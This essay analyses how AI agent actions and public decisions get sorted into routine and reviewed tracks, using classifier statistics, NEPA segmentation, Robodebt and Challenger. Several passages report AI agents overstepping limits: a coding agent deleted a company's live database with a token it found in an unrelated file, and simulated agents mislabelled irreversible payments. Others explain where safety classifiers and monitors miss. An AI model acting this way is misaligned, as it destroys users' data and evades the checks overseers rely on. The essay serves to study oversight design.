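Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93 per cent. Either rate could be consistent with perfect attention, because most requests are harmless. If one in a thousand is dangerous, a user who never makes a mistake will approve 99.9 per cent. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude shows them, which is a better sign of inattention because it suggests they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to read.

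Anthropic tested attention directly in a coding study, for which a research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. During each session, one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

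In this study, a person and the classifier together would have done hardly any better than the classifier alone. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those, so adding their judgment would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's errors, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

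The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic also sells the product that the comparison favours, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study. Even so, the testers caught only 5 per cent of dangers after 50 prompts, so real users could be several times as attentive and still miss most of them.

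People can also write their own fixed lists to avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules permitted almost anything. Because the decision-makers wrote these lists themselves, the lists reflected their bias towards getting on with the work.

### How often classifiers miss

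The accuracy of Claude Code's classifier depends heavily on what people test it on. Anthropic also changed the classifier between some of the tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test on ambiguous tasks.

| What the classifier judged | Number | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary use | 10,000 | Not measured | 0.4% |
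| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Plainly dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The classifier does well when the danger is plain but badly when it is unclear what the user has authorised. In the ambiguous tasks, the user's aim was clear, but the instructions didn't specify how far the agent could go or how much risk was acceptable. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 93 never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the user's project, which auto mode allows without that check. Counting those, the system as a whole missed 81 per cent of the dangerous actions. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17 per cent, since they deliberately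 chose hard cases, but those are the cases a slow track is meant for.

Anthropic's 17 per cent miss rate is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate for such actions could easily be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A better account of which actions are destructive wouldn't correct that error.

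The design also shows that reducing false alarms can let through more actions the user wouldn't want. Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. A quick check blocks 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 per cent of those that exceed the user's wishes. A slower check then reconsiders whatever the quick one blocked, which cuts false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raises misses to 17 per cent. For every 100 actions of each kind, the slower check lets through about eight more harmless ones and about ten more that exceed the user's wishes.

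Other companies report similar systems. OpenAI's agent Codex sends requests to leave its restricted workspace to a separate AI reviewer. OpenAI says the reviewer approves around 99 per cent of them and that people are interrupted about 200 times less often. Those figures measure convenience, but *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a safety figure from OpenAI, that the reviewer catches 90.3 per cent of actions that go further than the user wanted. OpenAI tested this partly on invented cases, because its employees' ordinary use contained too few dangerous ones.

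The programming company Cursor had the same difficulty, as its employees Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. They also ran the same cases repeatedly and found some that the classifier might allow six times and block four times. Cursor treats such a split as a sign that its instructions are unclear, and rewrites them. An organisation could also use split results as an easy way to pick out cases to send to a person.

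### When consequential decisions are rare

When consequential decisions are rare, even a good sorter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 decisions are consequential, and the sorter catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. It catches 9 and misses 1, but also flags about 50 of the 990 routine decisions. The slow track receives about 59 decisions, of which 9, or about 15 per cent, belong there.

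At a million decisions, a sorter with the same accuracy sends 58,500 to the slow track and misses 1,000 consequential ones. An organisation that could tolerate one missed case may not survive a thousand. To miss only one, the sorter would have to catch 99.99 per cent of the consequential decisions, a far higher rate than any in the tests above.

Anthropic's measured rates give a similar result. Suppose one action in 1,000 exceeds the user's wishes. In a million actions, a classifier that misses 17 per cent of these harmful actions and blocks 0.4 per cent of the others would stop 830 harmful actions, let 170 through, and block about 4,000 harmless ones. With the miss rate from the ambiguous tasks, it would let about 700 harmful actions through.

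The formula for when deliberation is worth its cost also applies to flags, and OpenAI uses a similar one for software that reviews code. In the example with 59 flags, suppose that checking a flag costs $100 and each false alarm does a further $50 of damage by delaying the work. A flag is then worth pursuing only if

0.15 × saving > $100 + 0.85 × $50,

which requires a saving of at least $950 for each consequential decision. If the people on the slow track catch only 60 per cent of the errors that reach them, the required saving rises to about $1,580.

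A fixed list that clears routine decisions before they reach the sorter can improve these odds. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises organisations whose reviewer receives too many mundane actions to change the boundary that sends them there, rather than teach the reviewer to approve them. If a list clears 900 of the 990 routine decisions in the example, the sorter wrongly flags only about 5 of the remaining 90. Two thirds of its flags are then genuine, so whoever reads them has good reason to pay attention. But the gain disappears if the list is too broad. If it also clears two of the ten consequential decisions, the number missed rises from 1 to 2.8, and no improvement to the sorter can recover those two.

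Organisations also struggle to measure their own miss rate. In the example, the fast track receives about 941 decisions, one of which is consequential. An auditor who checks 100 of them at random has about an 11 per cent chance of finding it. Organisations can estimate the rate much sooner by planting known dangerous cases, as Anthropic did with its testers, but the estimate covers only the kinds of danger they thought to plant.

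### Should an AI sort its own actions

An agent that sorts its own actions has a record of every step, including what it read, while a separate classifier may have much less. Anthropic removes the agent's own remarks and search results from the classifier's input to keep agents from persuading it to make a bad decision. The classifier therefore can't tell whether an agent about to cancel a job found the job's name or made it up.

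Some evidence suggests that agents can recognise when they need help. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. About 11 per cent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments, and nobody has shown that its questions came before the actions that would have done the most harm.

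The strongest reason against letting an agent sort its own decisions is that the same misunderstanding can cause both the bad action and the failure to flag it. An agent that mistakes a shared database for its own test copy will delete it and, for the same reason, classify the deletion as routine. Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful mistakes. A separate sorter that catches 90 per cent of them, whatever their cause, misses 10. If the agent sorts with equal skill, but half of its mistakes come from misunderstandings that also mislead its sorting, it catches 45 of the other 50 and misses 55 in total.

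Training can make this worse. Claw Times quotes OpenAI as explaining that it uses a separate reviewer because training the main agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval step as one more obstacle. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. When one agent delegates work to another, the agent at the end of the chain may also treat an instruction as routine because it came from an agent, even though no person approved it.

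Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier seems to help it catch actions that go too far. The classifier did worse at this when Anthropic let it read the agent's remarks and tool results. When it received only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe similar choices in law, where judges keep some relevant evidence from juries because it would prejudice them.

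A separate classifier is still only partly independent of the model it checks. In the first version of auto mode, one Claude model checked another's work, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make more similar errors. Using a different company's model might reduce the overlap in errors, though probably not by much.

It is probably best to let an agent send its own actions to the slow track but never to the fast one. The separate sorter in the example misses 10 mistakes. If the agent also flags 45 per cent of those, only 5 or 6 get through, and if it misunderstands an action, people are no worse protected than they were with the sorter alone. The drawback is extra false alarms, and if an agent asked about everything, its users would soon stop reading its requests.

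### Sorters for a whole society

None of these rates applies to a parliament. Researchers can test a classifier on a thousand commands whose effects they know, but no government has made enough decisions about digital minds or AI-controlled armies to test its sorting that way. People can still examine a government's incentives. A government that wants an AI system for its police is the decision-maker, and it has the same reason as the council's manager to call the purchase routine.

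Handing the sorting to an independent commission would help, but politicians don't always delegate for good reasons. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit explain that legislatures turn to agencies when they lack knowledge, can't agree, or want someone else to take the blame. The sixteenth-century writer Jean Bodin recommended independent judges to monarchs partly to deflect blame. Delegation can also move power from elected people to unelected ones. A commission that could only require a debate, leaving the decision to parliament, would take much less power than one that made the decision itself, though it could still kill a proposal by delaying it long enough.

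Societies do have the advantage of making few such decisions, so they can tolerate more false alarms. Suppose a parliament faces 200 AI-related decisions a year, 10 of them consequential. A committee that spotted 60 per cent of the consequential ones and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would miss four. If three independent bodies were each that accurate, and any one of them could send a decision to the slow track, the expected number missed would fall to 10 × 0.4³, or about 0.6. False alarms would rise from about 10 to 27 a year, which a parliament could probably handle, whereas the same rise in the false-alarm rate across a million agent actions would add more than 90,000 reviews.

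The calculation assumes that the three bodies make unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes will be related if the same party appoints all three, or if each asks the same AI model which decisions deserve attention.

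## How consequential steps come to be labelled routine

A sorter can judge every decision correctly as presented and still miss a consequential one, because it may arrive in a form that looks routine. People can split a large choice into small ones, put it in a class that needs no review, gradually get used to it, or replace a question of judgment with a calculation. Few of them mean to deceive anyone, so looking for bad faith won't uncover most of these cases.

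### Splitting a large choice

Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains without its travellers ever deciding to give them up. The trains ran in all weathers, but people used them mainly when bad weather made it hard to drive, fly or take the bus. Fares didn't cover the cost of the service, so the railway ended it. The economist Alfred Kahn (1966) used this case in *The tyranny of small decisions* to show that small choices can add up to a large result that the people making them didn't want.

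Suppose 1,000 residents would each pay $20 a year to know that a train will run in a snowstorm, and the railway loses $15,000 a year on the line. The residents value the service at $5,000 more than the loss, but the railway sells only tickets for particular trips, so it closes the line. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reprints a passage in which Kahn wrote that consumers wouldn't necessarily have voted for that outcome "if that large decision had ever been presented for their ...".

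An AI agent can run up a large risk in the same way. Suppose its supervisor sends any step with less than a 1 per cent chance of irreversible loss to the fast track, and every step of a job has a 0.1 per cent chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one loss in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

She would probably refuse a job with those odds, but every step in it passes her rule. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives a related bound. If a share ρ of a task's actions can be freely undone, an agent that takes n steps will, on average, take at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that it can't freely undo. At the 0.8 per cent rate of irreversible actions that Anthropic measured, the bound is eight in every 1,000 steps.

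A sorter who compares expected losses with expected gains is harder to fool. If each step gains $20 but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an irreversible $100,000 loss, its expected loss is $100, so it fails the comparison. Splitting a decision into steps defeats this sorter only when the steps do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. For example, if a wood's birds survive until half the trees are gone, a company can fell four separate tenths of the wood without visible harm. A reviewer who assesses each tenth separately will approve all four, and anyone who then fells another tenth will wipe out the birds.

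The US National Environmental Policy Act requires a full impact statement only for actions with significant effects, so a developer can avoid one by seeking approval for a piece at a time. The legal term for this is segmentation. Between 2010 and 2013, the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company added a second, wider pipe along the eastern part of a line that carries gas to New Jersey. It submitted the work as four projects, of roughly 130, 7, 40 and 8 miles. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviewed them separately and found that the 40-mile project would have no significant impact. Environmental groups claimed that the 40-mile project cleared 265 acres of forest and that the four projects together permanently deforested 628 acres.

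In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that FERC had broken the law by ignoring the other three projects. FERC argued that each project added its own capacity, which the company had sold under separate contracts. The judges replied that the same gas flows through all the new sections, that no natural end points divide them, and that FERC hadn't shown that any section had substantial use without the others. The projects also overlapped in time. The first added 350,000 units of daily capacity with 130 miles of pipe, and the third added 636,000 with only 40 miles, because each new length of pipe adds more capacity when it joins others.

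Those tests suggest asking, for other choices too, whether anyone would take this step if they knew the later ones would never follow. A council that lets an AI system decide a tenth of its benefits claims could answer yes, since it would save some money and learn something even if the trial went no further. A council probably couldn't answer yes if it were paying for software able to handle every claim while saying it was approving only the purchase.

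American agencies now have more freedom to assess projects individually. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) used to bar them from avoiding a finding that an action was significant by "breaking it down into small component parts". The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew that rule in 2025, along with the rest of its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act, and made the withdrawal final in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). In May 2025 the Supreme Court also ruled that agencies need not analyse the effects of projects separate in time or place from the one under review (Kranz and Perls, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, 2025).

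The Court left room for considering closely linked projects together, such as housing that a developer builds next door to a ski resort at the same time, an example quoted by JD Supra. But NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted four cases in 2025 in which challengers complained of segmentation or of connected projects that an agency had left out, and the agencies won all four. Four cases are too few to show whether judges have become more tolerant or the complaints were weak. In *One Year After Seven County* (2026), WilmerHale expects the legal risk to fall further as courts apply agencies' new procedures, which no longer expressly require agencies to add up the effects of several projects.

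### Classes that need no review

Under the same Act, an agency can declare in advance that a category of actions normally has no significant effect. It can then approve each one in days or weeks, whereas the law allows a year for a middle-level assessment and two years for a full impact statement. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, found that these categorical exclusions made up 91 per cent of about 32,000 federal reviews of energy projects. Their data are incomplete for several agencies, but the share was 96 per cent at the Department of Energy and 87 per cent at the Bureau of Land Management, which have the fullest records. Nobody has a dependable figure for the whole government. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014) that counts of most types of review weren't readily available.

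The high share is reasonable, since a sorting system that works should send most decisions to the fast track. Spending just one month on each of the roughly 28,700 excluded energy reviews would take about 2,400 years of staff time. Zapatka and Landau also found that agencies gave closer scrutiny to solar projects with more generating capacity, as the law intends.

But the share of decisions that are exempt can differ greatly from the share of consequences they account for. An earlier GAO report covered 3,018 projects in which the US Forest Service cleared or treated vegetation from 2003 to 2005. The Service used exclusions for about 72 per cent of the projects, but the rest, which received a fuller review, accounted for 3.4 million of the 6.3 million acres. Projects given the fuller review averaged about 4,000 acres, and excluded ones about 1,300, or roughly two square miles.

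The main weakness of an exempt class is that its actions only "normally" have to be free of significant effects. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (2026) interprets "normally" as "considerably more often than not". If nine times in ten meets that standard, a class that agencies use 1,000 times could include 100 actions with significant effects. Agencies have to look for extraordinary circumstances to catch these actions, but if they find one, they can still use the exclusion if they decide that significant harm is unlikely or change the project to avoid it.

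The guidance also makes classes easier to create and copy. Agencies can borrow from more than 2,000 exclusions written by over 80 agencies, and can keep using a borrowed one after the original agency drops it, provided the reasoning behind it still holds. They don't have to seek public comment on a new exclusion. Greenberg Traurig's *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* notes that the previous rules and guidance required this, and warns that the change may create risks for projects that rely on borrowed exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026) describes the aim as building more projects faster, because an exclusion can sometimes shorten a process from several years to a few weeks.

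A class is no longer sound when its members stop resembling the cases that justified it. An agency can check for this by tracking the average size of excluded projects and how often staff find an extraordinary circumstance that calls for an exception. If staff have applied an exclusion 5,000 times without ever finding one, either the excluded projects are unusually safe or staff have stopped checking for exceptions.

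The European Union's AI Act lets developers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify for an exemption from its high-risk rules. The Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk, such as deciding who is entitled to public benefits, and requires developers of such systems to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Under Article 6(3), a developer may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it appears on the list. The system must not profile people, must pose no significant risk of harm, and must do one of four limited things: carry out a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for a person's assessment.

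Without this exemption, software that finds duplicate applications would carry the same duties as software that refuses them. But a developer gains from having its system placed in the lighter category, much as device makers gain from claiming that a new product is like an old one. Whether a system merely prepares an assessment also depends on people the developer doesn't control. Suppose a program summarises claimants' letters for benefits officers. If the officers stop opening the letters, they will decide claims from the summaries alone, even when a summary leaves out a rent increase. An office can look for this by counting how often officers reach a conclusion the summary didn't suggest.

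The law that amended the Act in 2026, known as the Omnibus, postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027 but kept the exemption. Developers who claim the exemption must write down their reasons and register the system in a public database. The European Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the member states insisted on keeping it. Registration at least gives outsiders a list of systems to question. Because the duties don't apply yet, nobody knows how many developers will claim the exemption or how many of their claims will be sound.

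### Drift

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were meant to seal. Engineers had first found a damaged ring in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The design allowed for no damage, but they studied the ring, concluded that it had sealed the joint with margin to spare, and accepted the risk. When later flights brought worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance and rejected the common explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules.

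The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying because the weather would be much colder than in any launch they had experience with. Their managers overruled them, partly because the engineers couldn't prove that the cold was dangerous. By then the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because even if 12 per cent of launches were fatal, there would be about a one in twenty chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

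One sign of drift is that people loosen a limit after each breach with no new evidence except that the last breach did no harm. Limits can be too strict, and engineers have good reason to adopt a wider one if it passes proper testing. But a harmless breach doesn't show how much margin remains. Users of AI agents drift in the same way when they approve a long series of harmless requests and then write a rule that permits nearly everything. One safeguard is to keep the original limit on record next to the current one and ask someone new whether they would have agreed to the whole change at once.

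People can drift into the biggest choices of their lives. In *Big Decisions: Opting, Converting, Drifting* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit described big decisions as ones that transform the person who makes them, can't be revoked, and leave the rejected alternative lingering in the mind. People usually know when they face one, but someone who drifts carries on one step at a time and realises only in retrospect that the steps added up to a big decision. For example, someone who takes a one-year job abroad and extends it nine times may have emigrated without ever deciding to.

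In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply a similar argument to humanity. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people because people vote and choose what to buy, and because institutions depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A company or government that replaces people with cheaper AI has less need to keep them content. No AI system has to plot against anyone. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, and those who refuse fall behind their competitors. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that need few workers can lobby a government that no longer depends on workers' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over the future through a series of ordinary steps.

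If people handed over to AI 5 per cent of their remaining decisions each year, they would still make about 60 per cent of the original decisions after ten years and 21 per cent after thirty. Because no single year would look like a turning point, anyone who waited for a consequential step before calling for slow deliberation would never find one.

A good reply is that people don't lose power just because they stop doing the work. A landlord who hires an agent still owns the building, and citizens who no longer have jobs still have votes. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners can ask them to watch for a loss of control and help reverse it. On this view, the dangers are AI that doesn't obey and a few people owning most of it, and both involve particular choices that someone could review.

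The reply works well against the claim that nobody would be in control, but less well against the claim that most people wouldn't be. Property and votes have value only while courts, police and officials uphold them, and the people who direct those bodies would need the public less. The evidence that institutions abandon people they no longer need is mostly historical analogy, such as with states that live on oil revenue and rely less on taxing their citizens. This evidence justifies measuring the trend, but not treating the outcome as likely. A government could track how much of its revenue comes from taxes on wages, and how many of its decisions a person could still explain and reverse.

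### Turning a judgment into a calculation

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly, and the amount a person can claim depends on their earnings in that fortnight. From 2015 the government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpayments. Its software took people's yearly earnings from the tax office, divided them evenly among the fortnights, and compared the result with the earnings they had reported. The method was simple division, not AI, but it shows what can happen when a machine takes over a legal judgment.

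Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she correctly claims benefits. Averaging her income over the year gives $1,000 for every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $200 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid $400 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed and owes $5,200, when she owes nothing.

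Officials had used averages before, but they had usually treated a mismatch as a reason to make enquiries, such as asking an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, a mismatch became a debt unless the claimant disproved it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Instead of establishing whether someone had earned too much in the fortnights when she claimed, the process checked whether two numbers differed, which software could do far more cheaply. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to, at one point, 20,000 a week.

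A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, yet the proposal sent to ministers the next year said no change in the law was needed. In 2021 a federal judge approved a settlement with the victims and put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million. The Commission found that the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it saved. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

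Some warnings were visible early. Under the old procedure, an official had to find out certain information, but the new one left that work to the claimant. From 2017, a member of the appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that an average couldn't by itself prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, so each ruling helped only the person who brought the case. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, just before it conceded a court case over one woman's debt.

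### A limit on the total

The most direct remedy for splitting is to keep a running total. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how irreversible it is, and an agent must stop and ask for renewed permission once its total score reaches a limit the commander has set. In the paper's example, eight surveillance drones have budgets of 5 each, but the group's budget is 25 rather than the combined 40, so the group can reach its limit while every drone is still within its own.

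Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents that share one owner. Each could spend up to $50,000 on an order, while the owner could tolerate unrecoverable losses of up to $250,000. A warning of rising prices then prompted them all to try to buy at once. With only the individual caps in place, the agents exceeded the owner's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. This twentyfold increase matches the increase in the number of agents, because Mohammadi kept the owner's limit fixed. A company that adds agents without revising what each may do is in the same situation.

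The software deducts a possible loss from the budget before each purchase. In the simulation, buyers lost a quarter of a purchase's value on average, and no more than 52 per cent in 95 cases out of 100. The software therefore deducted 52 per cent of each order's value, so a $15,000 order used up $7,800 and about 32 such orders exhausted the budget. Actual losses came to about half the limit, and no run exceeded it. A circuit breaker that halted the agents after their losses reached the limit did worse, because it reacted only to losses that were already irreversible. When those losses were detected late, they reached 2.2 times the limit.

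The budget improved safety but reduced useful work. It let through only 14 per cent of the purchases in the rush, and ordinary purchases afterwards had to wait until it was renewed. Doubling the budget let more purchases through, but about a third of runs then exceeded the owner's limit. Whoever takes the action that pushes the total over the budget also bears the whole delay, even if earlier actions were more dangerous.

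Mislabelled actions can also defeat a budget. When agents passed off final payments as refundable ones, losses exceeded the limit in 77 per cent of runs. When the event that set off the rush also made refunds harder to get, cutting the average recovery from 75 to 25 per cent, losses exceeded the limit in 59 per cent. The second failure is more worrying because every label was correct under ordinary conditions. Mohammadi suggests charging unrecognised actions at the highest rate that could apply, and regards pricing shared risks as the main unsolved problem. The test was a simulation with invented prices, so it shows that individual caps can fail but not how well a budget would protect a real company.

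Governments would find such a budget harder to set, because a lost forest, a weaker court and a vanished skill can't be measured in a common unit. But they can still limit individual quantities. For example, a council might require a public vote before software decides more than a fifth of its claims, however small each increase is.

### Reopening the label

A routine label can be set to expire. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, notes that under a standing approval, a person exercises judgment when granting the approval rather than when the action is taken. It advises limiting each approval to a particular command or resource, making approvals revocable, and reconfirming the riskier ones at fixed intervals. It also warns against approving every future action of a given type. Guidance from the Council on Environmental Quality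 (2010), now withdrawn, gave American agencies similar advice on how to review exclusions periodically.

Reviewing 2,000 exclusions once a decade would mean 200 reviews a year, and reviewers might soon renew them by habit, as Parliament does with British income tax. Renewal is a better check if somebody has to examine a fresh sample of cases first. Expiry dates suit labels that come from exempt classes or drift, because those labels were often reasonable when people adopted them.

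An organisation can also decide in advance which events will make it reconsider a label, such as a change in what a system is used for or a run of lost appeals. If only 1 per cent of a department's decisions were wrong, the chance of losing three or more of ten randomly chosen appeals would be about one in 9,000. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so three losses wouldn't prove that the whole class of decisions is unsound, but they should at least prompt a check of the reasoning behind it. With such a trigger, the tribunal's rulings against Robodebt would have forced a legal review in 2017. However, people predictably keep just below numerical triggers. For example, a company that needs a review for any pipeline over ten miles may apply to build nine miles.

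People outside an organisation notice things that its staff have stopped seeing, provided they can find out what happened. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator may have a complete technical record of an AI agent's actions while the person affected has no notice of the decision, no reference number and nowhere to complain. An organisation can provide all three fairly cheaply, but answering the complaints costs more, and some people will complain only to delay a project they dislike.

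Outside challenges can also succeed too late. The groups that objected to the Tennessee Gas pipeline told FERC in November 2010 that the company was splitting its upgrade. They won in court in June 2014, after the company had finished building, and the judges could only send the review back to FERC. A challenge protects something irreplaceable only if the step is paused while the complaint is heard. Pausing for every complaint would give any opponent a veto, so it makes sense to pause only irreversible steps.

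### Checking cases at random

A random audit is the best protection against mistakes that nobody has thought of because, unlike complaints, triggers and expiry dates, it doesn't depend on somebody suspecting a label or setting a rule for it. Its drawback is the number of cases it needs. If a share p of the decisions on the fast track don't belong there, a random sample of n fast-track decisions has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^n of including at least one of the misplaced ones. For a 95 per cent chance, n has to be about 3 ÷ p.

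| Share wrongly labelled routine | Cases to check if the auditor always recognises a mistake | Cases to check if the auditor recognises 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 50,000 |

Checking 3,000 cases at 15 minutes each takes 750 hours, or about twenty weeks of one person's work. An auditor who finds no mistakes can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, but a million decisions could still include hundreds of mistakes. She can find mistakes faster by taking part of her sample from cases with a known warning sign, such as a project just under the size limit. If mistakes are ten times as common there, she needs a tenth as many checks to find one. The rest of the sample should stay random, because warning signs only help find the kinds of mistake that people already know about. Such audits are of little use for a society's largest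 choices, which are too few to sample.

The number of cases an auditor checks matters less when they all share one flaw, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. An auditor could have found the flaw in a single file by asking what law allowed the government to treat an average as a person's income, but could have missed it in every file by checking only whether the software had divided correctly.

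## Five decisions sorted from start to finish

The five decisions in this section range from a single software command to a spacecraft that builds copies of itself. For each one, somebody has to define the decision, rate its irreversibility, scale and novelty from 0 to 10, estimate what would be lost by waiting, and choose a track. The ratings, and any probabilities or sums of money without a named source, are the author's estimates. Sensible people could disagree about many of them, and sometimes changing one disputed figure would change the track.

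### A coding agent and a live database

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*), Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it found a mismatch in its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. In nine seconds, that one command deleted the live data and the backups in the same volume.

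On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his business customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data. It recovered the data soon afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete and quotes Crane's confirmation of 27 April.

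The unit to sort here is the deletion command, together with everything it would destroy, including the backups. Pausing the agent at every earlier step would have wasted time. PocketOS's earlier decision to create the token also deserved some thought. Crane wanted the token only for managing web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account.

Irreversibility rates 8. At the time, Railway carried out deletion requests like the agent's immediately, and only Railway's own staff could try to recover the data. The later recovery doesn't lower the rating much, because a sorter has to go by what people know at the time, and for more than a day even Railway didn't know whether the data could be recovered. Scale rates 5, because the deletion affected one small company and the businesses that depend on it. Novelty rates only 1, because people deleted the wrong databases by mistake long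 before AI agents existed.

Suppose that 1 per cent of an agent's requests to delete a volume are mistakes, and that an unrecoverable mistake costs $200,000. Suppose also that a person who reads the request catches 90 per cent of the mistakes, and that asking costs $10. By the threshold formula, asking saves

0.01 × $200,000 × 0.9 = $1,800

on average, so the deletion belongs on the slow track. If people caught only 13.6 per cent of the mistakes, which is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, asking would still save $272.

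The slow track lasts only minutes in this case. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. The request should also state that the volume holds live data and where the backups are. The wait ends when a person approves or refuses, and if nobody answers, the agent leaves the volume alone. Waghmare and Sufi propose an alternative in which an agent can treat some changes as restorable if the system saves the earlier state and confirms the saved copy before the change goes ahead. If the save fails, the action goes back to its original, stricter class.

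A reasonable second rater who knew Railway from its website would have chosen the fast track. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to change their minds, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once. A rater who assumed that the 48 hours applied everywhere would expect a mistake to cause only a short interruption, costing perhaps $500. Asking would then save $4.50 and cost $10.

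Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to every deletion, so the second rater's figures are now better, provided somebody notices the mistake in time. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes because his customers' work had stopped, but a company might not notice for months that an old archive was gone. On the same figures, asking becomes worthwhile again if more than about one in 330 mistaken deletions goes unnoticed for two days.

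Even a successful recovery doesn't quite restore the earlier state. PocketOS had been running on its old backup in the meantime, so putting the recovered database straight back would have erased whatever customers had entered since, as in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with later edits.

### Cancelling contracts for veterans' services

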